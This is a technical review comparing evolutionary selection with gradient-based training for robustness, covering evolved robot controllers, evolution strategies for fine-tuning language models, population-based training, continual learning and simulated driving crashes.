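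Pagliuca and Nolfi also corrected for a kind of survivorship bias. The controller with the highest score in a whole run has often just had easy trials, so they retested the best controller of each generation under new conditions, 500 times in the pole task, and chose the winner from those results.

These studies show how to evolve controllers that cope with ordinary variation, but they provide much less evidence about rare lethal events. Both maximized an average score, although Pagliuca and Nolfi mention that engineers can select for the worst-case score instead. The final tests used conditions from the same ranges as the training trials, and even the best controllers still dropped the poles often.

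### Simulated mass extinctions

In *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015) tried something much closer to a shared catastrophe. They evolved controllers for a wheeled robot in a maze and for a two-legged walking robot. They divided the ground into a grid of 400 squares for the maze and 1,600 for the walker. Each square was a niche that could support a limited number of controllers, and a controller belonged to the square where its robot ended its trial.

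At each extinction, the program picked five occupied squares at random and deleted every controller in the others. Extinctions happened every 300, 600 or 900 generations, or at random intervals between 300 and 900. Control populations had no extinctions.

The researchers measured *evolvability*, the capacity to produce offspring that behave in new ways, by making 200 mutants of a controller and counting how many different squares the mutants' robots reached. For both robots, average evolvability was significantly higher by generation 5,000 in every population with extinctions than in the controls. Populations also refilled the empty squares faster after later extinctions than after earlier ones.

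No trait of a controller could help it survive an extinction, but its lineage was more likely to survive if it had spread across more squares. If a lineage occupies a tenth of the squares, the chance that at least one of the five spared squares contains a member is about 41%. If it occupies half of them, the chance is about 97%. Lineages whose offspring behave in varied ways spread faster, so repeated extinctions favoured them. Without extinctions, this advantage fades once the squares fill up, as it does in the model from *Evolvability Is Inevitable* that Lehman and Miikkulainen extended.

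On this measure, evolvability is close to the opposite of parameter robustness. Random changes to the weights of a highly evolvable controller send its robot to many different places, whereas a controller with parameter robustness would behave much the same after such changes. Neither property shows whether the walker would stay upright if someone pushed it. An evolvable lineage may produce a descendant that copes with a new danger, but that doesn't help the current robot cope with it.

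Populations that went through extinctions every 600 generations did significantly better than the controls at both maze-solving and walking. With extinctions every 300 generations, the best walker went almost twice as far as the best one from the control runs. However, the study did not test the robots against new disturbances. Lehman and Miikkulainen also acknowledge that they exaggerated how severe and frequent extinctions are.

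Engineers can get evolvability without killing any controllers. In *Quality Evolvability ES*, Katona, Franks and Walker (2021) point out that extinctions reward evolvability only indirectly, and that a controller can benefit by happening to be novel without being evolvable. Their method uses an estimated gradient to optimize a network directly for having offspring that are both varied and good at the task.

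### A six-legged robot that recovers from damage

The most impressive evolved robustness in this field comes from a robot that was never damaged during evolution. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot with 18 motors and a large collection of gaits to try if it broke.

The researchers evolved the collection of gaits in a simulator, using an intact robot on flat ground. Each gait depends on 36 numbers that set how far and when the joints move. The researchers sorted gaits by the share of time each of the six feet spends on the ground, with five possible levels per foot, which gives 15,625 types. Their program, MAP-Elites, picks a stored gait at random, changes some of its numbers, and simulates the result for five seconds. It keeps the new gait if it is the first of its type or faster than the stored one. A slow gait can therefore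 survive for the whole run if it is the fastest of its type.

After 40 million simulations, which took about two weeks, the map contained roughly 13,000 gaits. Lehman and colleagues report that the team had assumed no robot could walk without its feet touching the ground, but the program found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

When the real robot's speed drops, it starts to search the map. It doesn't diagnose the damage. It predicts the speed of each gait as

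predicted speed = speed in simulation + correction from tests of similar gaits

The robot tries the gait with the best combination of predicted speed and uncertainty, measures how fast it actually moves, and updates its predictions for similar gaits. For example, if a gait that relies heavily on the left middle leg fails, the predicted speeds of similar gaits fall too. The search stops when the robot has found a gait at least 90% as fast as the highest speed it still predicts for any gait.

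Cully and colleagues tested this 40 times in each of six conditions. The table gives median speeds, in metres per second, for the gaits the robot found and for a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by search |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
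| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials.

The researchers tested which part of the method mattered most by removing parts of it in simulations where the robot had lost one leg. After 17 trials, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second. Picking gaits from the map at random reached 0.21. Without the map, a standard search over the 36 numbers reached 0.04, and a gradient method reached 0.02. Most of the robustness therefore came from the variety of gaits in the map, and the guided search added to it. Selection improved the map, whose gaits averaged 0.22 metres per second, compared with 0.06 in a map made from purely random gaits.

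The gradient method's poor result is weak evidence against gradient training in general. The method needed 15 trials to estimate each gradient, so it could make only one update in 17 trials. It also started from a random gait with no practice in the simulator, while the map drew on 40 million simulated trials.

The robot can recover only if the map contains a movement that still works. In a related experiment, Cully and colleagues damaged a robotic arm in 14 ways. The arm always reached its target in 12 of these cases, but in the other two it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs because the map lacked the movements it needed. The six-legged robot also performed less well on slopes steeper than about ten degrees.

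Searching by trial also requires the robot to survive its failed attempts. A robot can run eight trials safely on level ground, but at the edge of a stairwell it may not survive the first. The tarantulas that lost two legs did not need such a search, because they changed gait in their first runs.

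## The same network trained by selection and by gradient

The comparison between the six-legged robot's map of evolved gaits and a gradient method was uneven. A fairer comparison would train the same network on the same task by both methods, then test both trained networks under disturbance. Researchers have come close to this with simulated bodies and, since 2025, with language models. Most of them used an evolution strategy (ES), which mutates and scores copies of a network but falls between selection and gradient training.

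### An average over altered copies

Each round of an ES starts from a single network, the parent. The program makes many copies, changes every weight in each copy by a small random amount, and scores the copies on the task. It then shifts the parent's weights towards the changes in copies that scored well and away from those in copies that scored badly. Finally, it discards all the copies.

Let f(w) be the score of a network with weights w. Ordinary gradient training looks for the weights that score highest themselves:

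maximize f(w)

The ES that most of these studies use, which dates from 2017, looks for weights whose altered copies score highest on average:

maximize the average of f(w + σe)

Here, e is a list of random numbers, one per weight, with new numbers drawn for each copy from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. σ sets how widely the copies scatter around the parent.

The two objectives can have different optima. Suppose a network has one weight, and scores 100 if the weight is within 0.1 of 1, 60 if it is within 1 of 5, and zero otherwise. The first objective is highest on the narrow peak around 1. Under the second, the better peak depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, copies of a parent at 1 average about 16 points, because only about 16% of them land on the narrow peak. Copies of a parent at 5 average about 57, because about 95% of them land on the broad peak. If σ is 0.05, the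 averages are about 95 and 60, so the narrow peak is better under both objectives.

The copies' scores also show that an edge is near before the parent reaches it. The parent scores 60 anywhere on the broad peak, so its own score doesn't indicate which way to move. But if its weight is 5.9 and σ is 0.5, about 42% of its copies fall off the edge and their average score drops to 35. An ES would move this parent towards the middle, so it can make progress even with an all-or-nothing score.

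An engineer can optimize the evolution strategies (ES) objective without selection. The method is to add random noise to a network's weights, compute the ordinary gradient at the noisy weights, and average the gradients over many draws of the noise. If the score changes smoothly with the weights, that average is exactly the gradient of the ES objective.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018) explored the difference on artificial landscapes with two weights. One had high scores in a ring around a hole where the score was zero. When the copies were widely scattered, the ES put the parent in the middle of the hole, because most of the copies then landed on the ring. The copies' average score was high, but the parent had the worst possible score.

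In another landscape, a strip of zero scores separated the parent from a better region. The ES crossed the strip when some of its copies landed on the far side and scored well, and it stayed back from the edge when there was no better region beyond it. A plain gradient method stopped at the edge in both cases. With enough momentum, which keeps the weights moving in their previous direction, it crossed the strip but also went over the edge when there was no better region to reach.

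### A humanoid with altered weights

Lehman and colleagues then trained networks with the same layout and about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk. They trained some with the ES, some with a genetic algorithm, and some with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning that limits how much each update can change the policy. They chose networks that scored about 6,000, a standard mark for a competent gait, so that they could compare robustness at similar levels of skill.

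They took ten networks from each method and made 1,000 randomly altered versions of each. They ran every version through 100 trials, then divided the median version's score by the original network's score. A result of 0.5 means the typical altered version did half as well as the original.

The ES networks were the most robust to these changes, followed by TRPO's and then the genetic algorithm's. TRPO's networks were more robust than the genetic algorithm's even though TRPO never altered weights at random during training and never removed a network. The genetic algorithm kept only the best 5% of its 12,501 networks in each of a thousand generations and used more than 60 times as many trials as the ES, but it produced less parameter robustness than training by gradient did.

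The comparison is not entirely even, because the test used random changes with a standard deviation of 0.02, and only the ES networks had been trained with changes that large. The genetic algorithm used a standard deviation of 0.00224, because larger mutations rarely left a working network and made evolution unstable. But its networks also did worse than TRPO's when the researchers altered them by this smaller amount, about a ninth of the amount used on TRPO's networks.

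The number of copies each survivor leaves may explain this. If 5% of networks survive, each survivor leaves about 20 mutated copies, so even a fragile parent's line can continue after 19 of them die. A sturdier parent leaves more survivors, which is how high mutation rates produce "survival of the flattest", but this advantage is indirect and weak when mutations are small. In the ES, every copy that fails directly lowers the average.

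In this experiment, networks were made more robust by an objective that counted the failures of altered copies against their parent, not by the killing itself. Those failures came from changes in the weights, and Lehman and colleagues left open whether networks that tolerate such changes also cope better with outside disturbances, such as a push or a patch of ice.

### Luck in the training conditions

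The ES did worse than a gradient method when the surroundings varied a lot during training. *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Milano and Nolfi, 2022) compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a gradient-based method similar to TRPO. Agents learned Slime Volley, a simple volleyball game, against a fixed opponent. The game launches the ball at a random angle and speed, so a beginner's score depends mostly on whether the ball heads for its own side. PPO quickly produced good players, while the ES failed.

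Milano and Nolfi attribute PPO's success to its advantage estimate. PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation, then subtracts this from the reward the agent actually gets:

advantage = reward obtained − reward expected

Suppose the agent can expect 8 points after an easy launch and 2 after a hard one, but it scores 7 and 4 respectively. An ES that compared the raw scores would favour whatever the agent did to earn the 7. PPO would discourage those actions, whose advantage is −1, and encourage the actions that earned the 4, whose advantage is +2. This works only if the predictions of the expected scores are fairly accurate.

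The ES learned to play once the researchers made the conditions fairer by following each random launch with its mirror image towards the other side, so that every agent received the same mix of launches to each side. The ES makes its copies in pairs, adding random changes to the weights of one copy and subtracting the same changes from the other. The researchers also gave both copies in a pair the same launches, so the difference between their scores depended much less on luck, and the ES did better still. Noisy scores had caused its weakness, which the researchers largely corrected without using any gradient through the network.

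Natural selection has no such correction. A goat that dies in a hard winter leaves no more descendants than one that dies in a mild winter, even if it was the better animal. In a large herd, much of this luck averages out.

The volleyball results show how well each method learned under varied conditions, not how its agents performed when conditions later changed. The PPO network also had 256 internal units while the ES network had 64, so this was not strictly a test of the same network.

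Each method also produced agents with strategies suited to the type of noise it added in training. The ES varies the weights, but each copy then acts almost without randomness, while PPO adds random variation to the actions. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, ES agents moved the paddle to one spot and left it there. PPO agents could not rely on holding an exact position and learned to intercept the ball from different places, which earned higher scores. In another Atari game, Centipede, staying in one spot was the better strategy, and the ES agents scored higher.

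Milano and Nolfi also trained two simulated robots, a hopper and a two-legged walker, with and without a bonus for staying upright. The ES agents learned to walk without the bonus, but with it they stood still, which was enough to earn it. The PPO agents needed the bonus because without it they fell over after a few steps. Pressure to avoid falling can therefore help one training method and harm another, and it can produce a robot that never falls because it doesn't walk.

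### A simulated rat on bumps

Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, trained controllers for a simulated rat to stand and to run at five speeds on flat ground, then tested them on bumps up to four centimetres high. A trial ended early if the rat's trunk touched the ground or its body tilted more than 45 degrees.

Two of the controllers were generic networks with the same layout and about 100,000 weights. The researchers trained one with a version of ES and the other with PPO. They used the same version of ES to train the third controller, a much smaller circuit modelled on the mammalian spinal cord, which had about 2,200 adjustable parameters. They also compared setting a target angle for each joint with controlling pairs of opposing springs that worked roughly like muscles.

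With target angles, the ES network collapsed on bumps higher than about one centimetre, while the PPO network did about as well as the spinal circuit. With the muscle-like springs, the ES network's score dropped sharply even on small bumps, and the spinal circuit did best at every bump height. If an ES generally made networks robust to changes in their surroundings, the ES network should have done better.

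The way the networks moved may explain the difference. The ES network ran with small, repetitive steps and an abnormal posture, which might work well only on flat ground. The PPO network made large, erratic movements and used much more power, so its feet may have cleared more of the bumps.

Bhattasali and colleagues trained only one generic network for each combination of method and joint control. The ES networks also scored lower than the others on flat ground. Nobody altered the generic networks' weights to see whether the ES one had parameter robustness. The researchers say the test measures transfer to bumpy ground, not robustness in general.

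The spinal circuit succeeded because of its structure, since the same ES also trained the network that collapsed. Each limb has two groups of simulated neurons, one for bending and one for extending, that inhibit each other, and further connections coordinate the four limbs. The researchers tuned these connections by hand, starting from models of mammals' spinal cords, and kept them fixed during training. When they later varied the connection strengths at random, with a standard deviation of 50%, the rat still mostly trotted.

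That gives the advocates of selection some support, because evolution shaped the spinal cord and a circuit based on it handled terrain that its training had never included. But the researchers could copy the wiring without repeating the selection by death that produced it.

### Fine-tuning language models

Until recently, researchers thought ES would be impractical for networks with billions of weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a particular task. They made only 30 altered copies in each round, although the models had up to eight billion weights.

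The study compared ES with PPO and with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a gradient-based method widely used for language models. In GRPO, the model gives several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Across seven models, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO.

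A second experiment rewarded a model for short answers. GRPO sometimes led it to print a few nonsensical symbols instead of an answer. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour prevented this. ES never produced such output in these tests, even without a penalty, and its results varied much less between runs than GRPO's.

Qiu and colleagues explain this with the broad-peak argument. A trick that raises the reward may depend on precise weights, so most altered copies of the model would fail at it and the average reward would stay low. They also expect models trained this way to be harder to attack, based on earlier work, but they did not test this. None of their tasks included a rare disaster.

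ES's lead on Countdown disappeared in a later comparison. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used Qiu and colleagues' ES program with a different implementation of GRPO. For one 1.5-billion-weight model that both groups tested, Qiu and colleagues had reported 37% accuracy with ES and at most 15% with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues got 53% with ES and 56% with GRPO. GRPO also scored higher in six of their other seven comparisons, mostly by a few points. The choice of settings can evidently affect accuracy more than the choice between ES and GRPO.

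*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GRPO did better on mathematics problems when a model had one attempt. ES did better when the model had several attempts and only one had to succeed, because GRPO made the model's answers less varied. The study also ran the two methods one after the other to get some of each benefit.

### Forgetting as drift

Training on a new task can damage abilities that the task doesn't use. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a standard test of common sense. With ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. ES also moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting values as GRPO did. Abdi and colleagues think these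 large changes caused the forgetting, though they measured it with only one model and one older ability.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that the damage depends on how long ES runs. They trained a model with four billion weights on four tasks in turn. With 300 rounds of ES per task, the model got clearly worse at the earlier tasks. With 100 rounds it was more stable, but less so than with GRPO. Its accuracy on Countdown, the first task, fell from 75% to 65% by the end, averaged over three runs, while GRPO's rose from 69% to 71%.

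They also tested abilities outside the four tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 100 rounds of ES per task.

| Ability | Original model | After ES | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 77.5 | 73.8 | 78.3 |
| Following instructions | 79.7 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

ES therefore doesn't damage every ability. But Hoy and colleagues could explain why it moves the weights so far. Their version of ES updates the parent in each round by

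change in weights = (α/N) × sum of (Z × e) over the N copies

Here α sets the size of the step, e is the list of random changes in a copy, and Z is the copy's score relative to the others, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a weight has no effect on the task, the scores carry no information about it, but the formula still changes it by a random amount. These random changes accumulate. After T rounds, a model with d weights has moved a distance of about

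distance = √(α² × T × d/N)

With α at 0.00075, 100 rounds, four billion weights and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of 87, and the measured distance after the first task was 87.3. After all four tasks, the formula gives 173, and the measured distance was 173.0. GRPO had moved the model by only 1.8, because a gradient is zero for weights that don't affect the score. Nearly all the movement under ES was a random walk unrelated to the task.

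This closely resembles genetic drift, which is also stronger when N is small. A population can lose its defence against a rare danger, and ES can similarly degrade an ability that the current task never tests. GRPO leaves most of the relevant weights nearly unchanged, so the gradient method has the advantage in protecting against rare events, at least once a model already has the protection.

The original model must also be very tolerant of random changes, or it would have stopped working long before its weights had moved that far. ES and GRPO had moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, yet when Hoy and colleagues mixed the two resulting models' weights in various proportions, the mixtures did about as well as the two models themselves. Gradient training had produced the original model, so it can create a great deal of parameter robustness without selection. This tolerance has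 limits, since random changes eventually damaged the model's general abilities.

### Progress when every copy is worse

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that ES often improves a model without finding altered copies that beat their parent. They trained a model with seven billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, again with 30 copies per round. At first, many of the copies did better than the parent. Later, almost none did, but the parent kept improving.

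A single weight is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose that changing the weight by x gives a score of

80 + 2x − 8x²

The parent scores 80. A copy with the weight changed by +1 scores 74, and one with it changed by −1 scores 70. Both score below the parent, but the +1 copy scores higher, so the ES increases the parent's weight slightly. An increase of 0.1 raises the parent's score to 80.12. The changes of 1 were too large to improve the score, but the difference between the two copies' scores still gave the right direction.

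A rule that kept only the best network would make no progress here, because the parent would win every time. Dailey and colleagues also tried smaller random changes. These produced copies better than the parent, but training was slower because the differences between the copies' scores were mostly noise.

In an ES, the worst-scoring copies are as useful as the best, since the parent moves away from their changes. Selection by death can't use failures this way, even near misses such as bacteria that almost survived a disinfectant. Dailey and colleagues tested what the losing copies contribute by moving the parent only towards the best of the 30 copies, with steps of the usual size. The model still improved, but ended up clearly worse than when all 30 counted.

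## Populations of learners under changing tasks

An evolution strategy discards its altered copies after every round, before any of them can learn. Population-based training (PBT) instead keeps a group of networks and combines selection with gradient training. It trains each network by gradient descent and periodically replaces the worst ones with copies of the best.

### Gradient training with removal

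Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, designed PBT to adjust training settings while networks learn. One such setting is the learning rate, which determines how far each gradient step moves the weights. In their experiments with games, one version of PBT worked like this:

1. Start 10 to 80 networks, each with its own random weights and settings.
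2. Train each network by gradient for one to ten million game steps.
3. Rank the networks by their average score over their last ten trials.
4. Replace each network in the bottom 20% with a copy of one from the top 20%, multiply each of the copy's settings by 0.8 or 1.2, and go back to step 2.

A toy example shows why copying helps. Two learners each adjust two numbers, x and y, to maximize 1.2 − x² − y², starting with both numbers at 0.9. The first learner's gradient accounts only for x, and the second's only for y. Without copying, each learner brings one number to zero, leaves the other at 0.9, and ends with a score of about 0.4. With PBT, the weaker learner regularly copies the other's x and y, then lowers the number that the other had ignored. The pair reaches the maximum of 1.2. Changing the settings slightly after each copy improved the results only a little.

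Selection in PBT acts on weights and settings together. Unlike a newborn animal, a copy inherits everything its parent has learned. But the gradient still makes most of the changes to the weights, and rare failures seldom affect the ranking. If a network fails disastrously in one trial in 1,000, there is only about a 1% chance that its last ten trials include such a failure.

PBT did better than the same number of networks trained separately with random settings. On 15 levels of a three-dimensional game, the best network averaged 106% of a human player's score with PBT and 93% without it. On four Atari games, it averaged 181% with PBT and 147% without it. Some of the gain came from luck, because PBT spreads the weights of any network that happens to explore well.

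### Removal that comes too soon

This advantage can reverse in longer runs. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) used population-based training (PBT) to train 32 PPO networks to control each of five simulated bodies, replacing the worst quarter every million steps. After 50 million steps, PBT mostly matched or beat separate training with random settings. After a billion steps, it had fallen behind on four of the five bodies. On a two-legged walker, it scored 3,870, compared with 7,005 for separate training.

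Part of the problem is the learning rate. Lowering it often raises the score immediately because the network refines what it already does. Networks still searching for something better then rank lower and are replaced. A simulated humanoid can get stuck running on one leg this way. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes the same weakness. But Doulazmi and colleagues found that PBT sometimes fell behind even when every network had the same fixed settings, because repeated copying made the population too uniform.

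Waiting longer between removals helped, and most versions that replaced networks every 10 to 50 million steps beat separate training. Four groups that used different intervals and exchanged their best networks did better still, scoring 9,545 on the walker. Frequent removal favours whatever helps before the next round, much as ground-nesting mutants took over the simulated bird population between floods.

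### Networks that stop learning

When tasks change, a network can forget old ones, but it can also get worse at learning new ones, which is called *loss of plasticity*. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell two kinds of image apart, then another two, and so on. It got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and with some learning rates it did worse.

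PPO had the same problem with a simulated ant. The ant learned to walk well, but it did worse and worse once the researchers began changing the friction of the floor every two million steps. Many of the network's artificial neurons had become dormant, meaning they hardly ever responded to any input.

Dohare and colleagues prevented this by occasionally resetting the units that contributed least to the network's output, about one every 200 updates in one network. They describe this as variation and selection among units, and conclude that gradient descent alone is not enough for continued learning. But on the image tasks, penalizing large weights was enough to keep the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks, without removing or randomly resetting any units. That seems to weaken the case that gradient training cannot do what selection does.

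In *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?*, Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) had networks report whether an odd number of input bits were on, starting with two bits and adding one at each level. PPO never got past the first level, although it solved the six-bit problem perfectly when trained on it from scratch. CMA-ES and NEAT, two of the evolutionary methods from the pole-balancing experiments, passed every level.

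The same study rewarded a simple robot for crossing seven points in a maze in the right order. NEAT reached five points on average, CMA-ES about three, and PPO only one. But when the robot had a more complex, ant-like body, NEAT also got no further than the first point.

### Twenty changes of task

The broadest comparison is *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026), which tested an ES, a GA, PPO, three PPO variants designed to preserve plasticity, and a version of PBT that copied weights but never altered settings. All methods trained the same policy networks, with 371 to 1.1 million weights, for the same number of simulated steps.

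The tasks included balancing a pole, driving an underpowered car up a hill, crossing a room, running with a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah, and solving physics puzzles from the Kinetix collection. Each run had 20 tasks. A change of task could shift all the sensor readings, alter the physics or reverse the controls. In some runs, two tasks alternated ten times. No method received a signal that the task had changed.

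They rescaled scores so that an untrained network got 0 and the method that learned best got 1, then used three measures:

- *Learning* is the average score on each task at the end of training on it.
- *Forgetting* is the score lost on a task by the end of the run or, when two tasks alternated, by the end of training on the other one.
- *Balance* is learning minus forgetting.

If a network reaches 0.9 on a task and later scores 0.4 on it, its forgetting is 0.5 and its balance is 0.4. Balance is therefore roughly a network's current score on its old tasks.

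The ES had the best balance in eight of the 18 settings, and its lead over every gradient method was statistically significant. No gradient method had a comparable lead over both evolutionary methods in any setting. The GA learned new tasks best in ten settings, but it forgot more than the ES in all 18. The PPO variants often learned better than plain PPO, but each forgot more in over half the settings.

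The gradient methods scored higher on HalfCheetah, whether or not the task changed. They also mostly did best on the smaller control tasks when the task never changed, so the evolutionary methods' advantage on those tasks depended on the task changing. Even on HalfCheetah, the ES kept more of its score on the old task than PBT did when sensor shifts or control directions alternated.

The ES failed clearly when the researchers reversed the controls in the hill-driving task. Nearly all its altered copies scored equally badly, so their scores gave no direction for improvement. The GA, whose population was more spread out, was the only method that fully learned both versions of the controls. A population can recover from a change even if only one member still succeeds.

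The researchers varied the time between task changes from 50 to 400 generations in three control problems, and average forgetting increased with longer gaps in all three. This would make it harder to retain responses to rare dangers, because a network trains on something else for long periods between them.

### What PBT owed to selection

Of the gradient methods, PBT had the best balance in eight settings. But its eight networks shared the training budget, so each made only an eighth as many updates as a single PPO network. Nisioti and colleagues therefore trained a single PPO network with the same reduced number of updates. The table shows how much of its score on a task each method kept after training on the next one, when the tasks differed by shifts in the sensor readings. In Acrobot, a network swings up a two-part pendulum.

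| Method | Acrobot | Hill driving | Pole balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, all updates | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| PPO, an eighth of the updates | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| PBT | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.23 |

The single network with fewer updates did about as well as PBT on Acrobot and hill driving, even though no networks were removed. PPO with a learning rate ten times lower gave similar results. PBT's members became near copies of one another within a few tasks, leaving little variety to select from.

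Selection did help on HalfCheetah, where an eighth of the updates was too few for a single network. When two sensor shifts alternated, PBT's learning score was 0.98, compared with 0.77 for the network trained alone. A version of PBT that also altered the training settings kept more than the ES on HalfCheetah, but the researchers left it out of the main comparison because no other gradient method could adjust its settings during the run.

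### Weights that solve both tasks

Nisioti and colleagues attribute the ES's balance to its preference for solutions whose weights can vary widely before the network fails a task. Suppose a network has a single weight, and solves task A when that weight is between 2 and 6 and task B when it is between 5 and 9. At 5.5 it solves both, so the weight can stay there when the task changes. If the network solves A only between 2.9 and 3.1, and B only between 7.9 and 8.1, it has to abandon one solution to reach the other. An ES maximizes the average score of altered copies of a network, so it favours wide ranges, which are more likely to overlap.

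To measure a region's width, the researchers made 64 randomly altered copies of a trained network. They measured the size of the changes as a fraction of the size of the original weights. *Neighbourhood width*, a measure of parameter robustness, is the fraction at which half the copies no longer solve the task. Across 13 settings, the ES's median width was 3.9 times PPO's. The researchers also altered the weights by a fixed fraction, 0.1, and counted how many copies solved both the current task and the next. Methods with more such copies tended to have a better balance, with a rank correlation of 0.77.

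Random changes might have been an unfair test of PPO, since gradients don't move weights at random. The researchers therefore also moved PPO's weights along the path that training had taken. The region was no wider in that direction.

They then tried the idea on artificial landscapes with two weights, where two tasks shared a flat region of good solutions. The ES stayed in the shared region, while the GA found it but ended there in only one of 24 runs. All networks in a flat region score the same, so the GA's population drifted until the next change of task pulled it away. With much smaller mutations, the GA stayed in the region in 21 of 24 runs. The ES also left the region when it scattered its copies too widely.

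This is some evidence that parameter robustness can help when the surroundings change, a question that Lehman and colleagues' humanoid experiment left open. But the correlation doesn't prove that width caused the better balance. In Kinetix, the ES's region was about as wide as PPO's, yet the ES learned the puzzles better. Adding noise to PPO's weights during training, which Nisioti and colleagues suggest for future work, would be a more direct test because it would give PPO a similar objective.

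### Keeping networks that behave differently

The GA can also protect variety by design. In the version of novelty search that Nisioti and colleagues used, a weak network can stay in the population if no fitter one behaves like it. They tested this on DeepSea, a game on a 12-row grid. The network gets a reward only if it moves right at all 12 steps, which random play achieves once in 4,096 attempts. Each new task changes which action moves the network right in each square, so the old solution stops working.

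The genetic algorithm's best network found the reward again after 57% of the changes with novelty search and 11% without it. But in their main comparison, the researchers scored each population by averaging its members' weights into one network, and novelty search often made that network worse. If members solve a task in different ways, their average may not solve it at all.

Variety helps only if it includes something the new task rewards. In the 2025 maze experiment, MAP-Elites, which also keeps networks that behave differently from one another, explored the whole maze but earned little reward because the robot had to cross the points in the right order.

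Gradient training can produce variety too. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a group of networks with PPO, without mutation or removal, and rewarded each network for behaving differently from other good ones. Their method produced diverse, high-scoring groups on simulated robots and Atari games, and they also applied it to language models. It is not yet known whether such a group would recover as often as novelty search did on DeepSea.

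An engineer can also avoid forgetting by storing old networks. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory*, Vicco Zarate and Vicco (2026) evolved small networks, saved the successful ones with a record of the physics they suited, and reused them when similar conditions returned. In pole balancing, the system succeeded in 83% of tests across five environments, though it adapted more slowly than PPO. The researchers don't credit evolution for the retention, and earlier systems stored gradient-trained networks in much the same way.

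### Tasks no network had met

Populations need many trials. In the pole-balancing experiments, Nisioti and colleagues ran the ES for 200 generations on each task, with 512 altered copies per generation and three trials per copy, for a total of 307,200 trials. A failed trial affected the population only through its score.

Performance immediately after a change is more relevant to lethal events, since an animal may get no second attempt. The researchers measured each network's score on the next task right after the switch, before any further training. The ES scored highest in 10 of the 14 settings. But tasks repeated in most of these settings, so the network had often already trained on the "next" task. The Kinetix runs used 20 different puzzles, once each, and no method could transfer its skills to a new puzzle without further training.

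## Robots and cars trained on simulated crashes

Engineers can include lethal events in gradient training by letting robots and cars crash in a simulator, without removing any networks. If policies trained this way become reliable under those dangers, that reliability doesn't depend on removing the networks that fail.

### How a crash changes the network

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, made crashes cost simulated cars both a direct penalty and their later rewards. A car that hits another vehicle gets

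reward = −C × (1 + 0.1v)

where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a number between 0 and 1, drawn at random for each car. With C at 1, a collision at 10 metres per second costs 2 points. Each waypoint on the car's route earns 0.25 points, so the crash cancels out eight waypoints, the most that a route contains. If C is 0.5 or more, the collision also ends the car's trial.

Trials also end when time runs out, after 20 to 40 seconds. When that happens, the program adds the network's estimate of the reward the car could still have earned, so that only a crash makes the car lose future reward.

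The network also learns from the moments before an impact, and even a near miss can improve its policy. PPO, the gradient method in most of these studies, scores each action by its advantage, which is the reward obtained minus the reward expected. If a car enters a bend too fast, its expected reward drops at once, and PPO makes that action less likely even if the car gets round the bend.

In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), simulated cars gained 1 point for reaching their goal and lost 0.75 points for each collision, but they kept driving after a crash. In 10,000 recorded traffic scenes not used in training, an average of 0.44% of the cars in a scene hit something and 0.31% left the road. Ending the trial after a crash, the feature most like death, was therefore not necessary for low crash rates. Each scene lasts only nine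 seconds, though, so these cars were still far more dangerous than human drivers.

### Random physics, pushes and faults

*Domain randomisation* means changing the simulated conditions at random between trials, such as friction, mass, the force of pushes, or which motors fail. The policy then has to work across the whole range:

maximize over w: the average over d of S(w, d)

Here w is the network's weights, d is one random draw of the conditions, and S is the score. This is still an average, but the engineer decides how rare each condition is. Engineers often use the method to close the reality gap. If the range of conditions includes the real robot's friction and mass, the real world is one more variation like those in training.

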